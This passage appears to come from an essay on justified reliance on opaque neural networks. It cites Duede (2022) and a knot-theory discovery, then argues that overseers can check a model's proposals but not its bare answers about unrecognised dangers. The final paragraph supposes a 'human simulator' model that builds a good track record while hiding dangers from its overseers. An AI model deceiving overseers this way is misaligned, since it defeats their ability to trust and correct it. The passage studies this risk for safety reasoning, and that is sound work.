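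Duede thinks that reliance on neural networks can be justified, though philosophers have yet to work out on what grounds. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their telescopes magnified, but they could rely on them because glass bends light in the same way every time. A neural network has no such fixed physical link to the things it describes. People can also rely on an expert they don't understand if somebody has examined the reasons behind the expert's claim, but nobody can yet examine a network's reasons in that way.

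*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) points out that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests where to look. For example, mathematicians wanted to know whether the geometry of a knot was related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They identified the three geometric measurements that mattered most to its predictions, made a conjecture, found exceptions, and proved a corrected version. The theorem depends only on the proof, so it would be true even if the network had been right by accident.

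Overseers can often use a model this way. If it proposes a drug or a bug fix, they can test the proposal without trusting the model, and a good record is only a reason to test its ideas first. They lose this protection when the model's answer is itself the evidence. If they ask whether a plan contains a danger that no person would recognise, and the model answers no, they have nothing else to test. A record of correct answers about dangers that people did recognise would not help, because a human simulator, like the one in the vault example, would have the same record.
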